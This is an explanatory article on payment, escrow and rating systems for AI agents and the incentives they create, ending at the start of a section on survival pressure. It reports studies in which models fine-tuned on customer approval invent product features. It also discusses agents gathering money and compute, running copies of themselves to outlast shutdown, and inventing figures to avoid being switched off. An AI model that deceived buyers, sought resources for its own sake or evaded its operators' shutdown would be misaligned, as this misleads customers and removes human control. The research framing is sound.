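# Incentives created by payment and reputation systems in AI agent economies

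## How AI agents pay, hire and rate one another

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as buying or selling, with little or no human approval of each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gains or loses from its actions. An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which AI agents transact with one another. A small one has existed since 2025, when agents gained a payment system of their own. Engineers have since added escrow contracts for hiring and public registries for ratings.

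The rules of payment and reputation systems create incentives by determining when a seller gets its money, who may record a complaint and how hard it is to start again under another name. An incentive is a feature of an agent's environment that gives one action a better payoff than another, whether or not anyone trained the agent on that payoff. For example, if a marketplace ranks sellers by number of past sales, a seller benefits from a long sales record, which it can build by serving customers or by buying from itself.

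Suppose a furniture importer asks its agent which ports charge the most for storage this month. The agent does not have the figures, so it finds a second agent, run by a company that collects data on port tariffs. It pays the second agent for a report and then publishes a rating of the work. The importer is the buying agent's principal, and the data company is the selling agent's. The two companies may never have heard of each other, and the buying agent may have no way to learn that the data company exists. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) stress in *Tempting the Agent* that the identity under which an agent trades need not lead back to anyone a court or a platform could hold to account.

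The tools for such a purchase appeared one at a time, according to Gatta and colleagues. The payment protocol x402 came first, in May 2025. A proposed standard for identities and ratings, ERC-8004, followed in August 2025, and one for escrow, ERC-8183, in February 2026. An ERC is a proposed convention for programs on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together and on which anyone can open an account, or "wallet". Programs stored on the ledger, called smart contracts, can hold money and release it under fixed conditions.

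### Payment

x402 takes its name from a status code. Web servers answer requests with numbered codes (404 means "not found"), and the code 402, "Payment Required", lay dormant for decades. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revived it. In the importer's case the exchange runs as follows.

1. The buying agent asks the seller's server for the tariff report.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: a price, the token it accepts and the wallet to pay.
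3. The agent signs an authorisation, a message that permits the transfer of that sum to that wallet, and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a go-between service that works for the server, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. It also pays the network's transaction fee, known as gas.
5. The server sends the report.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that no person reviews anything between the signature and the transfer. The sequence therefore has no step where controls that depend on a human decision, such as a confirmation screen or a review queue, could operate.

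Agents nearly always pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value moved in one stablecoin, USDC. Holders can exchange USDC for dollars, so what an agent earns from other agents also has value outside their markets. This is one form of what economists of agent markets call permeability. Agents use stablecoins rather than cards because of card fees. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain-security firm, notes that most agent payments are smaller than the roughly $0.30 fee on a card transaction. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research arm of USDC's issuer, Circle, found that the median x402 payment was one cent.

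Facilitators are off-ledger services. Several compete on Base, the low-fee network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum and that carries most x402 traffic, but one facilitator handles 63.54% of x402 payments there, according to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that the facilitator pays the gas. An extra payment therefore costs the buyer only the price, and a buyer who secretly owns the seller gets the price back and can make a million payments for almost nothing.

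x402 establishes that the buyer has paid. It does not test the report. A facilitator relays the transfer to the named seller and never returns funds, so a data company that sends last year's tariffs keeps the cent. That is tolerable for one cent, and the buyer can go elsewhere next time, but it leaves all the work of deterring bad sellers to whatever the buyer knows about them beforehand.

Other payment routes are designed to verify that the principal agreed to the purchase. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a review by the law firm Fenwick, lists this check among the tasks for which existing payment systems are poorly suited. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's permission in a signed mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy, which the other parties to a purchase can check. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than sixty partners, including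 Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. If the importer's agent bought port data by card under AP2, the seller would have evidence that the importer had authorised the spending, but not that the agent had chosen well.

Several other protocols also support agent payments. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP connects AI assistants to merchants so that users can buy things within a conversation. Stripe and Tempo built the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which competes more directly with x402 for payments between programs. Visa has its Trusted Agent Protocol, and *What Are Agentic Payments?* (0xKira, 2026) reports that Mastercard and PayPal have their own frameworks too. These systems overlap, since Google's AP2 and Stripe have both integrated x402, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402.

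Card and x402 payments create different incentives mainly because a card network is an intermediary that identifies the buyer and seller and can reverse a charge. An x402 seller needs only a wallet, which it can open and abandon for free.

### Hiring

The importer's agent has to find a seller before it can pay one. The main catalogue for x402 is Coinbase's Bazaar, where sellers register so that agents can find them. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings there that offered payment on Base. The listings led to only 811 distinct wallets, because two template services had generated more than three quarters of the catalogue. Of those wallets, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10 in total. The researchers also sent an unpaid request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, and 474 replied with a working demand for payment. An agent that picked a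 listing at random would quite likely find that it didn't work.

Coinbase opened Agentic.Market, a marketplace for x402 services, in April 2026, according to the news site TFTC. Ramji and colleagues report that such markets already rank sellers by number of payments, number of distinct buyers or total volume. A seller can raise all of these figures by paying itself.

Suppose the importer wants a month-long survey of forty ports for $60 instead of a one-cent report. Whoever goes first takes a risk, because the importer could pay a stranger and get nothing, or the stranger could work for a month and not be paid. The usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party or a contract holds the money until the buyer's side accepts or refuses the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, specifies a smart contract for this, with a client who pays, a provider who does the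 work and an evaluator who judges it. The contract identifies each of them only by a blockchain address.

The importer's agent, as client, opens a job with a description, an evaluator and an expiry time. It can name the provider at once or choose one later. While the job is open, the client and provider may each propose a budget, and the client may still cancel the job. The client then pays the budget into the contract. It has to state the amount it expects to pay, so if the budget changes at the last second, the payment fails instead of draining the client's wallet.

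From this point the client cannot withdraw the money on its own, which protects a provider who has started work. When the survey is ready, the provider submits a reference to it, typically a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. If the evaluator marks the job complete, the contract releases the money to the provider, minus any platform fee. If the evaluator rejects the job, the contract refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the expiry time, anyone may trigger a full refund.

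The provider's payment depends on the evaluator, and the draft leaves open who that is. The evaluator may be a hired third party or a smart contract that runs a mechanical check, such as verifying a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly. Crapis and colleagues also allow the client to be the evaluator when no outside judge is available, in which case the provider's only protection is the client's good faith. The expiry rule also favors the client, who can get a refund if the evaluator does nothing, even after the provider has submitted the work. A client who acts as its own evaluator and already has the survey can therefore keep both the survey and the $60 by never issuing a decision.

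Participants in the public discussion of *ERC-8183* have described the opposite abuse. If one party controls both the provider's and the evaluator's addresses, it can approve a job in which no work was done. The contract then pays out and the client gets nothing, but the ledger records an ordinary completed sale. Because the client names the evaluator, this works only if the client trusts an evaluator without checking it, as an agent choosing from a list of unfamiliar addresses plausibly might.

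Outside evaluators also cost money, and Ramji and colleagues observe that their fees and minimum job sizes, such as one dollar, far exceed a typical one-cent purchase. Escrow therefore suits the $60 survey but not the tariff report. Most agent payments are small, like the one for the tariff report, so the buyer has little to go on except the seller's record.

Crapis and colleagues tie escrow to such records through optional add-on contracts, called hooks, which run before and after each step of a job. One example hook supports bidding. Providers sign their offers privately, the client picks one, and the hook verifies that the chosen provider signed at that price. Other hooks could reject providers whose reputation falls below a threshold, or require extra safeguards from them. A faulty hook can block every step of a job except the refund after expiry, which is deliberately exempt from hooks.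 They also recommend recording each finished job in the ERC-8004 registries, as positive for the provider if the job is completed and negative or neutral if it is rejected. An expired job might count mildly against whichever side failed to act, which is the draft's only remedy for a client that doesn't respond.

### Rating

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposal to let agents find and judge partners from other organisations without an earlier relationship or a platform in the middle. The design has three registries, for identities, ratings and outside checks, each a smart contract that exists once per blockchain. Two of them have run on Ethereum since January 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, reports deployments on more than twenty networks.

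Anyone can register an agent in the identity registry, which gives the agent a number. The number is the same kind of token as a collectible NFT, and it points to a file that lists the agent's name, what it offers, the web addresses where it can be reached and the kinds of trust evidence it supports. The data company's agent might list an address for requests and declare that it relies on ratings. Because the identity is a token, its owner can sell it, and the agent's ratings go with it. Singh therefore advises buyers to check for changes of ownership before relying on an agent's history.

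The reputation registry stores the ratings that clients submit. Each rating has a number, up to two free-form labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to a longer file. In an example from Quicknode (2026), another infrastructure company, a client submits the value 85 with the label "quality". The longer file can include the task performed and a receipt for an x402 payment. Clients can revoke a rating, which flags it without deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply, so the data company could answer a complaint by showing that it gave a refund.

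The rules on who may rate an agent have loosened since the first draft. De Rossi and colleagues originally required every participant to register, and a client needed the seller's authorisation to leave feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site dropped registration for clients but kept authorisation, which it described as only a partial defence against spam. A seller could authorise its own fake customers and refuse real ones. The version now in operation has no authorisation step. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the one remaining restriction, which bars an agent's owner and appointed operators from rating that agent. The restriction applies to wallets rather than people, so an owner can get round it with a second wallet.

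The validation registry is meant for high-value work that merits an independent check. An agent's owner or operator asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, and only that validator may answer, with a result from 0 to 100. The validator might run the task again, with money at stake if it reports falsely, or confirm that the agent ran inside tamper-resistant hardware. The official system does not yet offer validation. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks by May 2026, and Singh reports that the developers have withdrawn it for rework. For now, the standard gives buyers only identities and ratings to rely on.

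The reputation registry stores ratings but has no official way to turn them into a score, so readers must do that themselves. Singh traces this to an early argument among the standard's developers that one universal score would invite monopoly and gaming. Clients can label their ratings however they like, so one may give 85 for "quality" and another 99.9 for uptime, and an average of the two would be meaningless. The contract does offer a summary function, but a reader has to supply a list of the clients whose ratings should count, as the documentation in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0* explains. This requirement is meant to keep out spam from invented clients, but the importer's agent must then know which reviewers to believe. Some websites choose for their visitors. Quicknode's explorer counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 that carry a label from its approved list. Another site could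 apply a different rule to the same records and rank the same sellers differently, so a seller's best way to raise its standing depends on which site its buyers consult.

By 13 May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had counted more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 ratings on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain. Only 3% of the registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file with at least one service address. *AgentValve* (2026), which summarizes this research, notes that more than 98% of the ratings have neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also linked most of the reviewers to coordinated fake identities. Ramji and colleagues report fewer than 4,000 ratings. The two totals are hard to reconcile unless the smaller one covers only ratings with some evidence of a transaction.

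*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on Ethereum's research forum, found that ordinary wallets supply most of the feedback and that registered agents rarely rate one another. Some of those wallets could be used by unregistered agents. Still, the full cycle, in which one agent finds another, pays it and leaves a rating with a receipt attached, has been designed but is not yet common.

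### How much trade there is

Almost every published estimate concerns x402, because its payments appear on public ledgers. These estimates exclude purchases that agents make by card or through a merchant's own checkout. Ramji and colleagues put MPP, the next largest system with public numbers, at about $270,000, compared with $6.1 million for x402 in their data.

| Source | Period | Coverage | Payments | Value |
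|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | x402 on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ramji and colleagues | March to August 2026 | x402 on 16 blockchains | 66.1 million | $6.1 million |
| Coinbase, quoted by TFTC | up to April 2026 | x402 | 165 million | $50 million |
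| Keyrock, quoted by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | payments by AI agents | 176 million | $73 million |

Visa gives another total for x402 since its launch: $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, after adjustments. Splunk's article reports a much higher rate, about $24 million in thirty days. At that rate, agents would take just over two months to match the total Hodge found over sixteen months.

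The estimates disagree partly because it is unclear which transfers count as x402 payments. The ledger doesn't record the request or the 402 reply, only a transfer that somebody else submitted on the payer's behalf. Ling and colleagues tried several definitions on the same data. Counting every transfer on Base that used the relevant kind of signed authorisation gave 140.3 million payments worth $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed such a payment gave $42 billion, because those addresses also handle large flows unrelated to x402. The team settled on authorised transfers relayed by a known x402 facilitator, which gave the $44.1 million in the table. Requiring a known facilitator removed under 3% of the authorised transfers but 94% of their value. A few large transfers can therefore make a dollar total for x402 wrong by a factor of ten or more, while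 barely changing the number of payments.

Hodge also started from a list of known facilitators, and the two results are close. Ling and colleagues found another $9.0 million on Solana, which brings their total to about $53 million.

It is unclear how much of this sum represents one party buying from another. Ling and colleagues traced where the wallets on Base got their money and where the receipts went. In 21.2% of payments, the payer and the payee were the same wallet, or the money circulated within a closed group. Most of these payments came from three wallets that paid themselves some 27 million times, almost all in November 2025, and then stopped within two seconds of one another. Another 63.8% were between wallets that the researchers could link, usually through a common source of funds. At lnpay, for example, the largest named operator in the data, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments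 into one account, and 98% of the receipts returned to the wallet that had funded the 337. A company that keeps wallets for many customers could produce similar links, so Ling and colleagues do not call the linked payments fake, but they do not accept them as evidence of independent trade either.

The remaining 15% of the payments, worth $12.8 million, went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify. Only $187,861 of this can be shown to have gone to a service in Coinbase's catalogue. The volume of independent trade on Base is between $187,861 and $20.3 million, the value of all payments not shown to be circular, and the ledger alone is not enough to narrow that range. The number of payments deserves even less weight than their dollar value, because anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million of them for about $356,000 in gas, which the facilitators would pay.

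Hodge got a similar result with a simpler method. Hodge excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.6 million of the original $52.7 million. In late 2025, much of the volume was speculation, apparently the minting of novelty "meme" tokens. One payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and services for AI agents grew again from the middle of the year. Monthly x402 transactions peaked in late 2025 and have since fallen, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*.

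Some genuine purchases may not involve an AI agent. Any program can pay through x402, and the ledger does not record whether an AI controls a wallet, as the data company Bitquery acknowledges in its own count. Hodge therefore applied two tests to the $25.6 million. Under the permissive test, a payer counted as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an ERC-8004 registration or purchases from more than one seller. Payers who met the permissive test accounted for 7.5% of the value, or roughly $1.9 million over sixteen months, and those who met the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $150,000.

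The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption behind both tests that an agent shops around and so pays varying prices, while a script repeatedly pays the same price. Hodge concedes that an agent with a single purpose would look like a script, and Ling and colleagues regard identical tiny payments as normal for an agent that calls a metered service. The importer's agent would fail even the permissive test if it bought the same one-cent tariff report every morning. The true share could therefore be higher than 7.5%, but it would have to be many times higher before agents' purchases over x402 exceeded a few million dollars a year.

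## How earnings and ratings come to shape an agent's behaviour

Attaching a wallet to a language model does not make the model more likely to seek money. When a buyer pays a cent for a tariff report, the money normally goes to a wallet that belongs to the selling agent's principal, not to the model that wrote the report. The model produces text by applying fixed numerical settings, called weights, to the text it is given, and a new entry on a payment ledger changes neither the weights nor that text.

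Market payoffs can still shape what the agent does, but only if something connects them to the model or to the decision to keep running it. This can happen in five ways.

| Route | Who sets it | How fast it acts | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal in the agent's instructions | The owner, or a developer working for the owner | At the next task | No |
| Sales and ratings in the agent's context or memory | The developer chooses which records the model reads; customers generate them | From one sale to the next | No |
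| Further training on market outcomes | Anyone who holds the weights or can use a fine-tuning service | Hours or days for each training run | Yes |
| Selection | Owners who copy or retire agents, and buyers who rehire them | Over many tasks | Not necessarily |
| The agent's budget | The owner, or a platform that limits spending | As soon as the limit changes | No |

### Routes that can leave the weights alone

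The simplest way to make an agent pursue earnings or ratings is to tell it to in its instructions. An owner who writes "maximise revenue" makes revenue the agent's goal, and can quickly remove that goal by deleting the sentence. Instructions often contain goals that can conflict. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) told models to write sales pitches that encourage customers to buy while staying true to the product description. These goals conflict when an invented feature would sell better.

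Sales and ratings can also reach the model as text. Many agents begin each task by reading a log of earlier ones, and if the log shows that only the low-priced offers sold, the model will probably make another low-priced offer. In *Agent Bazaar*, a set of simulated markets, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) gave firms in a price war a log of their best past days, ranked by a mix of profit and market health, and told them never to sell below cost. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash running all five firms, the share that went bankrupt fell from 87% to 7%. The log and the instruction were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated, but the result shows how much behaviour can change while the model's weights stay fixed. The ranking formula also matters, because ranking the days by profit alone would have given the firms different examples to follow.

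Selection can shape the behaviour of agents that have no goals or memory. If owners copy the agents that earn and shut down the rest, profitable habits become common, even if nobody knows which habits they are. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a small economy that works this way. All its agents run on the same unchanging model and differ only in their prompts, which state when to act and what to do. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions fit the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. Agents earn money for successful work and pay rent between tasks. The system deletes agents whose balance falls below zero and replaces them with amended versions. It also copies the richest agents with small changes to their prompts.

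On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short answers initially got 15.9% correct. After training, it got 57.0% in the best run and 43.9% on average. A single agent without the length limit scored 51.9%, which was better than the average run. A test on financial research gives stronger evidence that selection itself helped. The full system averaged 52.5% on that test, but the average fell to 33.5% when the researchers stopped copying rich agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped introducing amended versions of bankrupt ones.

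Buyers in an open market also select agents, based on what they can see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can improve its record by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Buyers who rehire based on that record will then favour agents that avoid hard jobs, whether or not those agents could do them well.

The budget determines how many model calls, tools and purchases an agent can afford, so it limits how much the agent can do without changing what the model is inclined to do. An agent's budget depends on its earnings if the owner returns part of the revenue to it, and on its ratings if a platform sets the limit by reputation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose transaction caps and mandatory oversight for agents with low trust, while agents with a high reputation would work with little intervention.

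### Training on customers' approval

Further training is the only route that changes the model itself, and its effects persist after the owner changes the instructions. El and Zou studied what happens when training rewards success with an audience. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for election and write social media posts.

In the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini from short biographies, then chose between the pitches and explained their choices. El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the customers' comments. Neither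 method penalises false claims.

The tests used 1,024 products that the models had not seen in training. Simulated customers chose between a trained model's pitch and an untrained one's. The sales measure was the share who chose the trained model's pitch, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch might count as deceptive under consumer-protection law. It agreed with human reviewers on 18 of 20 sampled pitches.

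| Model and training method | Customers' choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs, shown in the first and second rows of the table respectively. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Qwen had the largest relative increases in deception and almost no gain in sales, which makes it doubtful that deception won customers over.

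El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by facts such as age, education and income. Deceptive pitches became more common in all eight combinations of model, method and type of customer, but in four the increase was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the judge. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly reliable, but its size seems uncertain. Results on the other tasks were less consistent. For example, text feedback raised the share of social media posts with invented figures from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen, but lowered it from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

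One such falsehood appeared in a pitch for a watch case. The untrained model did not mention the case's material, but after training with text feedback, the model praised its soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentions silicone. Real people preferred the pitch from the text-feedback version of Llama in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

None of these customers, simulated or human, received a product, so nobody could find out that the case wasn't silicone, ask for a refund or leave a bad rating. All of the reward came before any false claim could be discovered. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented facts, which could reduce the effect. The size of the reduction depends on whether ratings are honest and whether sellers have to keep the name their ratings are attached to.

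Each training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the researchers' election training job, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell. They note that when the buyer is a language model, simulated customers closely resemble real ones. A seller's owner could then train it in conditions very close to its actual market.

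### Training on the health of the market

Karten and colleagues trained a model for a broader target. Their Economic Alignment Score is the average of four parts:

- stability: (1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility)
- integrity: the rate of detecting fraudulent sellers × (1 − the rate of buying from them)
- welfare: the share of the market that survives
- profit: the agent's own earnings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1

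An agent's own profit therefore accounts directly for only a quarter of the score. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with nine billion weights, in the price-war market and in a used-car market where one fraudster runs several seller accounts. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher reward. For the used-car buyer, 40% of the reward came from detecting fraud, 30% from the value of its own purchases and 30% from the health of the market.

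The model's overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of the 20 models tested. The next best open model, with 405 billion weights, scored 0.72. In the price war, the stability part of the score rose from 0.39 to between 0.62 and 0.64, depending on how hard the training markets were. The fraud detection rate rose only from 88% to 92%, but the later test was harder because the number of fraudulent accounts grew from three to about seven of the twelve sellers during training.

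A model trained on these measures can be expected to do well on them. The scores are relative to the best agent in each category, so adding a new model can change everyone else's. During training, the other participants ran on a fixed copy of the original model, and Karten and colleagues did not test the trained agent against rivals that adapt to it. The score also includes no term for the price consumers pay, and "welfare" measures only survival. In the price-war market, the average price settled near $2.00 for goods that cost $1.00 to supply, but firms that kept prices steady at a much higher level could still score well on stability.

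### What a change of reward does

The two studies suggest that market training produces the behaviour the reward measures, along with side effects that nobody asked for. However, they are not a controlled comparison, because they used different tasks, models and training methods. El and Zou trained sellers to write pitches, while Karten and colleagues trained a firm to set prices and a buyer to spot fraud. Neither team compared a seller trained on sales alone with the same seller trained on sales with a penalty for deception.

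In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), He, Cai and colleagues come closer to that experiment, although their task is not a market. They trained a model with four billion weights to find contradictions planted in software documentation, and varied the reward. One rule gave an agent credit for each real contradiction it reported and no penalty for false ones. Another used the F1 score, which balances the share of contradictions found against the share of reports that are right. A third subtracted half a point for every false report.

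These rules differ in how sure an agent should be before it reports something. Suppose a report has probability *q* of being right, a correct report earns one point, and a false one loses *c* points. Reporting then raises the agent's score on average when *q* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of half a point, the agent should stay silent unless it is more than one-third sure.

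| Reward | Confidence needed to report | Reports per run, early and late in training | Share correct, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for finds, no penalty | Above 0 | 0.8, then 36.0 | 34%, then 5% |
| F1 score | Half the current F1 score | 3.6, then 4.8 | 25%, then 20% |
| Half a point off for a false report | One-third | 3.1, then 0.8 to 1.8 | 28%, then 42% to 54% |

The directions of the changes match the calculation, but their sizes are not directly comparable because the run without a penalty lasted about three times as long as the others and the rules for dividing credit among agents differed. The penalty also led the model to stop reporting some real contradictions.

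Markets that rank sellers by number of payments resemble the first row, since a bad sale counts as much as a good one. An owner who trained a seller on that number would reward it for every sale. The owner also has limited reason to adopt a broader reward like Karten and colleagues', because much of the benefit goes to other people. When Karten and colleagues' trained agent took part in the price war, 68% of its untrained competitors survived, compared with none before the agent was trained.

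### Credit passed along a chain

Rewards are harder to assign when several agents contribute to one result. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose passing credit back along the chain. In their example, a user gets an answer from Agent 1, which relies on Agent 2, which relies on Agent 3, which relies on Agent 4. Agent 2 would receive credit for its part in Agent 1's success, Agent 3 for its part in Agent 2's, and so on. Credit would depend on how useful each agent's work was, not just on taking part. The researchers expect useful agents to gain reputation, charge more and specialise in what they do best.

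The proposal gives a principle without a formula, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the furniture importer promises to pay $1 for advice on which port to use next month if the advice turns out to be right. Each agent keeps part of what it receives and passes the rest back.

| Agent | Work | Share | What the share rewards | How the agent could overstate its part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
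| 1 | Recommends a port | 40 cents | Advice that proves right | Present Agent 2's analysis as its own and pass back less |
| 2 | Calculates the shipment's cost at each port | 25 cents | Calculations that Agent 1 uses | Report checks that it never ran |
| 3 | Compiles a table of storage charges | 20 cents | A table that Agent 2 relies on | Relabel Agent 4's findings as its own research |
| 4 | Finds notices of new charges | 15 cents | Notices that Agent 3 puts in the table | Send large numbers of irrelevant notices and claim credit for all of them |

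This arrangement improves on a fixed x402 fee in one respect, because Agent 4 earns its 15 cents only if the advice succeeds. But every agent except the first is rewarded for the work that the next agent credits, which may not be the work that helped the importer. Agent 1 also has an advantage because it divides the dollar first. If it passes back 50 cents instead of 60, it gains ten cents at the others' expense.

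The importer would struggle to detect any of this, since it deals only with Agent 1. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the same problem in a chain where A hires B and B hires C. A often cannot watch C directly, so B sends A a signed report on C's work. The signature proves that B wrote the report, but not that the report is true. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero therefore suggest that a trusted third party certify how B monitors its subcontractors.

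Splitting the payment equally would remove the argument over who did more, but it would reward agents for adding participants to the chain. Each of the four agents would get 25 cents. If Agent 3 split its work between two identities, each share would fall to 20 cents, but its owner would collect two shares, or 40 cents.

A more careful method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It considers every order in which the agents could have joined the job and pays each one the average value it added by joining. Suppose that without Agent 4 the table would use last month's notices and the advice would be worth 80 cents, while if any one of the other three were missing, the advice would be worth nothing. Agent 4 then adds 20 cents if it joins last and nothing otherwise. It joins last in a quarter of the possible orders, so it receives 5 cents, and the others get about 31.7 cents each.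 Irrelevant notices no longer earn Agent 4 anything. However, Agent 4 would gain if last month's notices disappeared, because the advice would then be worth nothing without it and its share would rise to 25 cents.

He et al. illustrate how the Shapley value treats duplicates and errors with an example in which two agents report the same real contradiction and a third makes only false reports. Equal team rewards give all three the same amount. The Shapley value splits the credit for the contradiction between the two agents that reported it and penalizes only the agent that made the false reports. An agent trained on rewards for its individual results more than doubled its F1 score when working alone, but groups of such agents did worse than untrained groups.

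The researchers could calculate these values because they had planted the contradictions and knew the answers. The importer would have to estimate what the advice would have been worth for each of the 15 possible groupings of four agents. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) includes a method that subtracts each agent's running costs, then calculates the shares exactly for small groups and estimates them by random sampling for larger ones. The method also uses the shares to decide which agents get future work and how much computing they may use, so errors in the shares would affect both decisions. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), the agents estimate their own contributions and then negotiate over the money, so each has a reason to estimate high.

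In Qi and colleagues' economy, an agent that wins the right to act pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so no one has to report a contribution. Applied to the importer's job, Agent 3 would pay Agent 4 15 cents for the notices, Agent 2 would pay Agent 3 35 cents for the table, and Agent 1 would pay Agent 2 60 cents for the calculations and collect the dollar. Each would keep the same amount as in the table. But an agent that pays too much for useless work loses its own money, and one that keeps doing so goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy works as a penalty there because the system controls who may enter, while the owner of a failed agent on an open network can open another wallet.

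## Why agents in a market gather money and compute

An agent that can go bankrupt has a reason to earn, whatever its task is. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued more generally that AI systems with very different goals would tend towards the same few drives, including acquiring resources and staying in operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and researchers now call it instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) illustrates it with self-preservation, since an agent that no longer exists cannot work towards any goal.

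Applied to money and compute, the argument has three steps.

1. An agent that pursues a goal favours actions that make success more likely.
2. Money and compute make success more likely for a wide range of goals, because they buy information, time to reason and other agents' work.
3. An agent will therefore tend to gather them, whatever its goal, unless gathering them costs too much or a rule it follows forbids it.

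Whether step 2 holds depends on the task. An agent that has to find this month's storage charges by noon gains nothing from an extra $1,000 once it has bought the report. Step 1 may fail too, because a language model can imitate habits from its training text without working out what would help. The argument is a reason to look for resource-gathering, but finding out how often it happens requires observing agents.

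An agent economy makes step 2 true of more tasks. A few years ago, a program could do little with $100, but an agent with a wallet can spend it on data, model calls and other agents without anyone approving the purchase. The agent can also save money for later tasks if unspent budget stays in its wallet. The furniture importer's agent would gain nothing by economising if unspent budget went back to the importer after each task. Finally, an owner can set an agent to run only if its balance is high enough.

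Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to live on its own earnings. Over a chosen period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ model calls + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose a seller of one-cent tariff reports spends 0.4 cents on model calls for each report and $15 a day on everything else. It keeps 0.6 cents per sale, so it must sell 2,500 reports a day to break even. A day without sales takes $15 from its savings, so it has a reason to hold a reserve.

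An agent that breaks even still depends on its owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that operators can shut down the model or the servers however much money is in the agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues agree that a self-funding agent tied to one host remains easy to stop. To outlast its host, it would have to rent other machines and start copies of itself faster than anyone could take them down.

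### Three reasons to earn

| Why the agent earns | Example | What should end the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner told it to | A seller's instructions include "maximise revenue" | Deleting the instruction |
| Money or compute helps with another goal | An agent takes another team's computing credits to finish a job | Making the credits useless for the job, or supplying enough of them |
| It will otherwise be shut down | A seller invents figures because it stops running at a zero balance | Removing the shutdown rule |

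An observer who sees only an agent's wallet cannot tell these reasons apart, but an experimenter can change one condition at a time and see which change matters. The last two reasons can overlap, since an agent may want to keep running only to finish its task. Most recent experiments concern survival pressure, a rule that shuts down or replaces an agent that doesn't earn enough.

### What survival pressure does

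*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a simulated social media market. In each round, a model read a news article and a discussion thread about a real viral event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. Posts earned karma, a score modelled on upvotes. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those that dehumanised a group or advocated violence.

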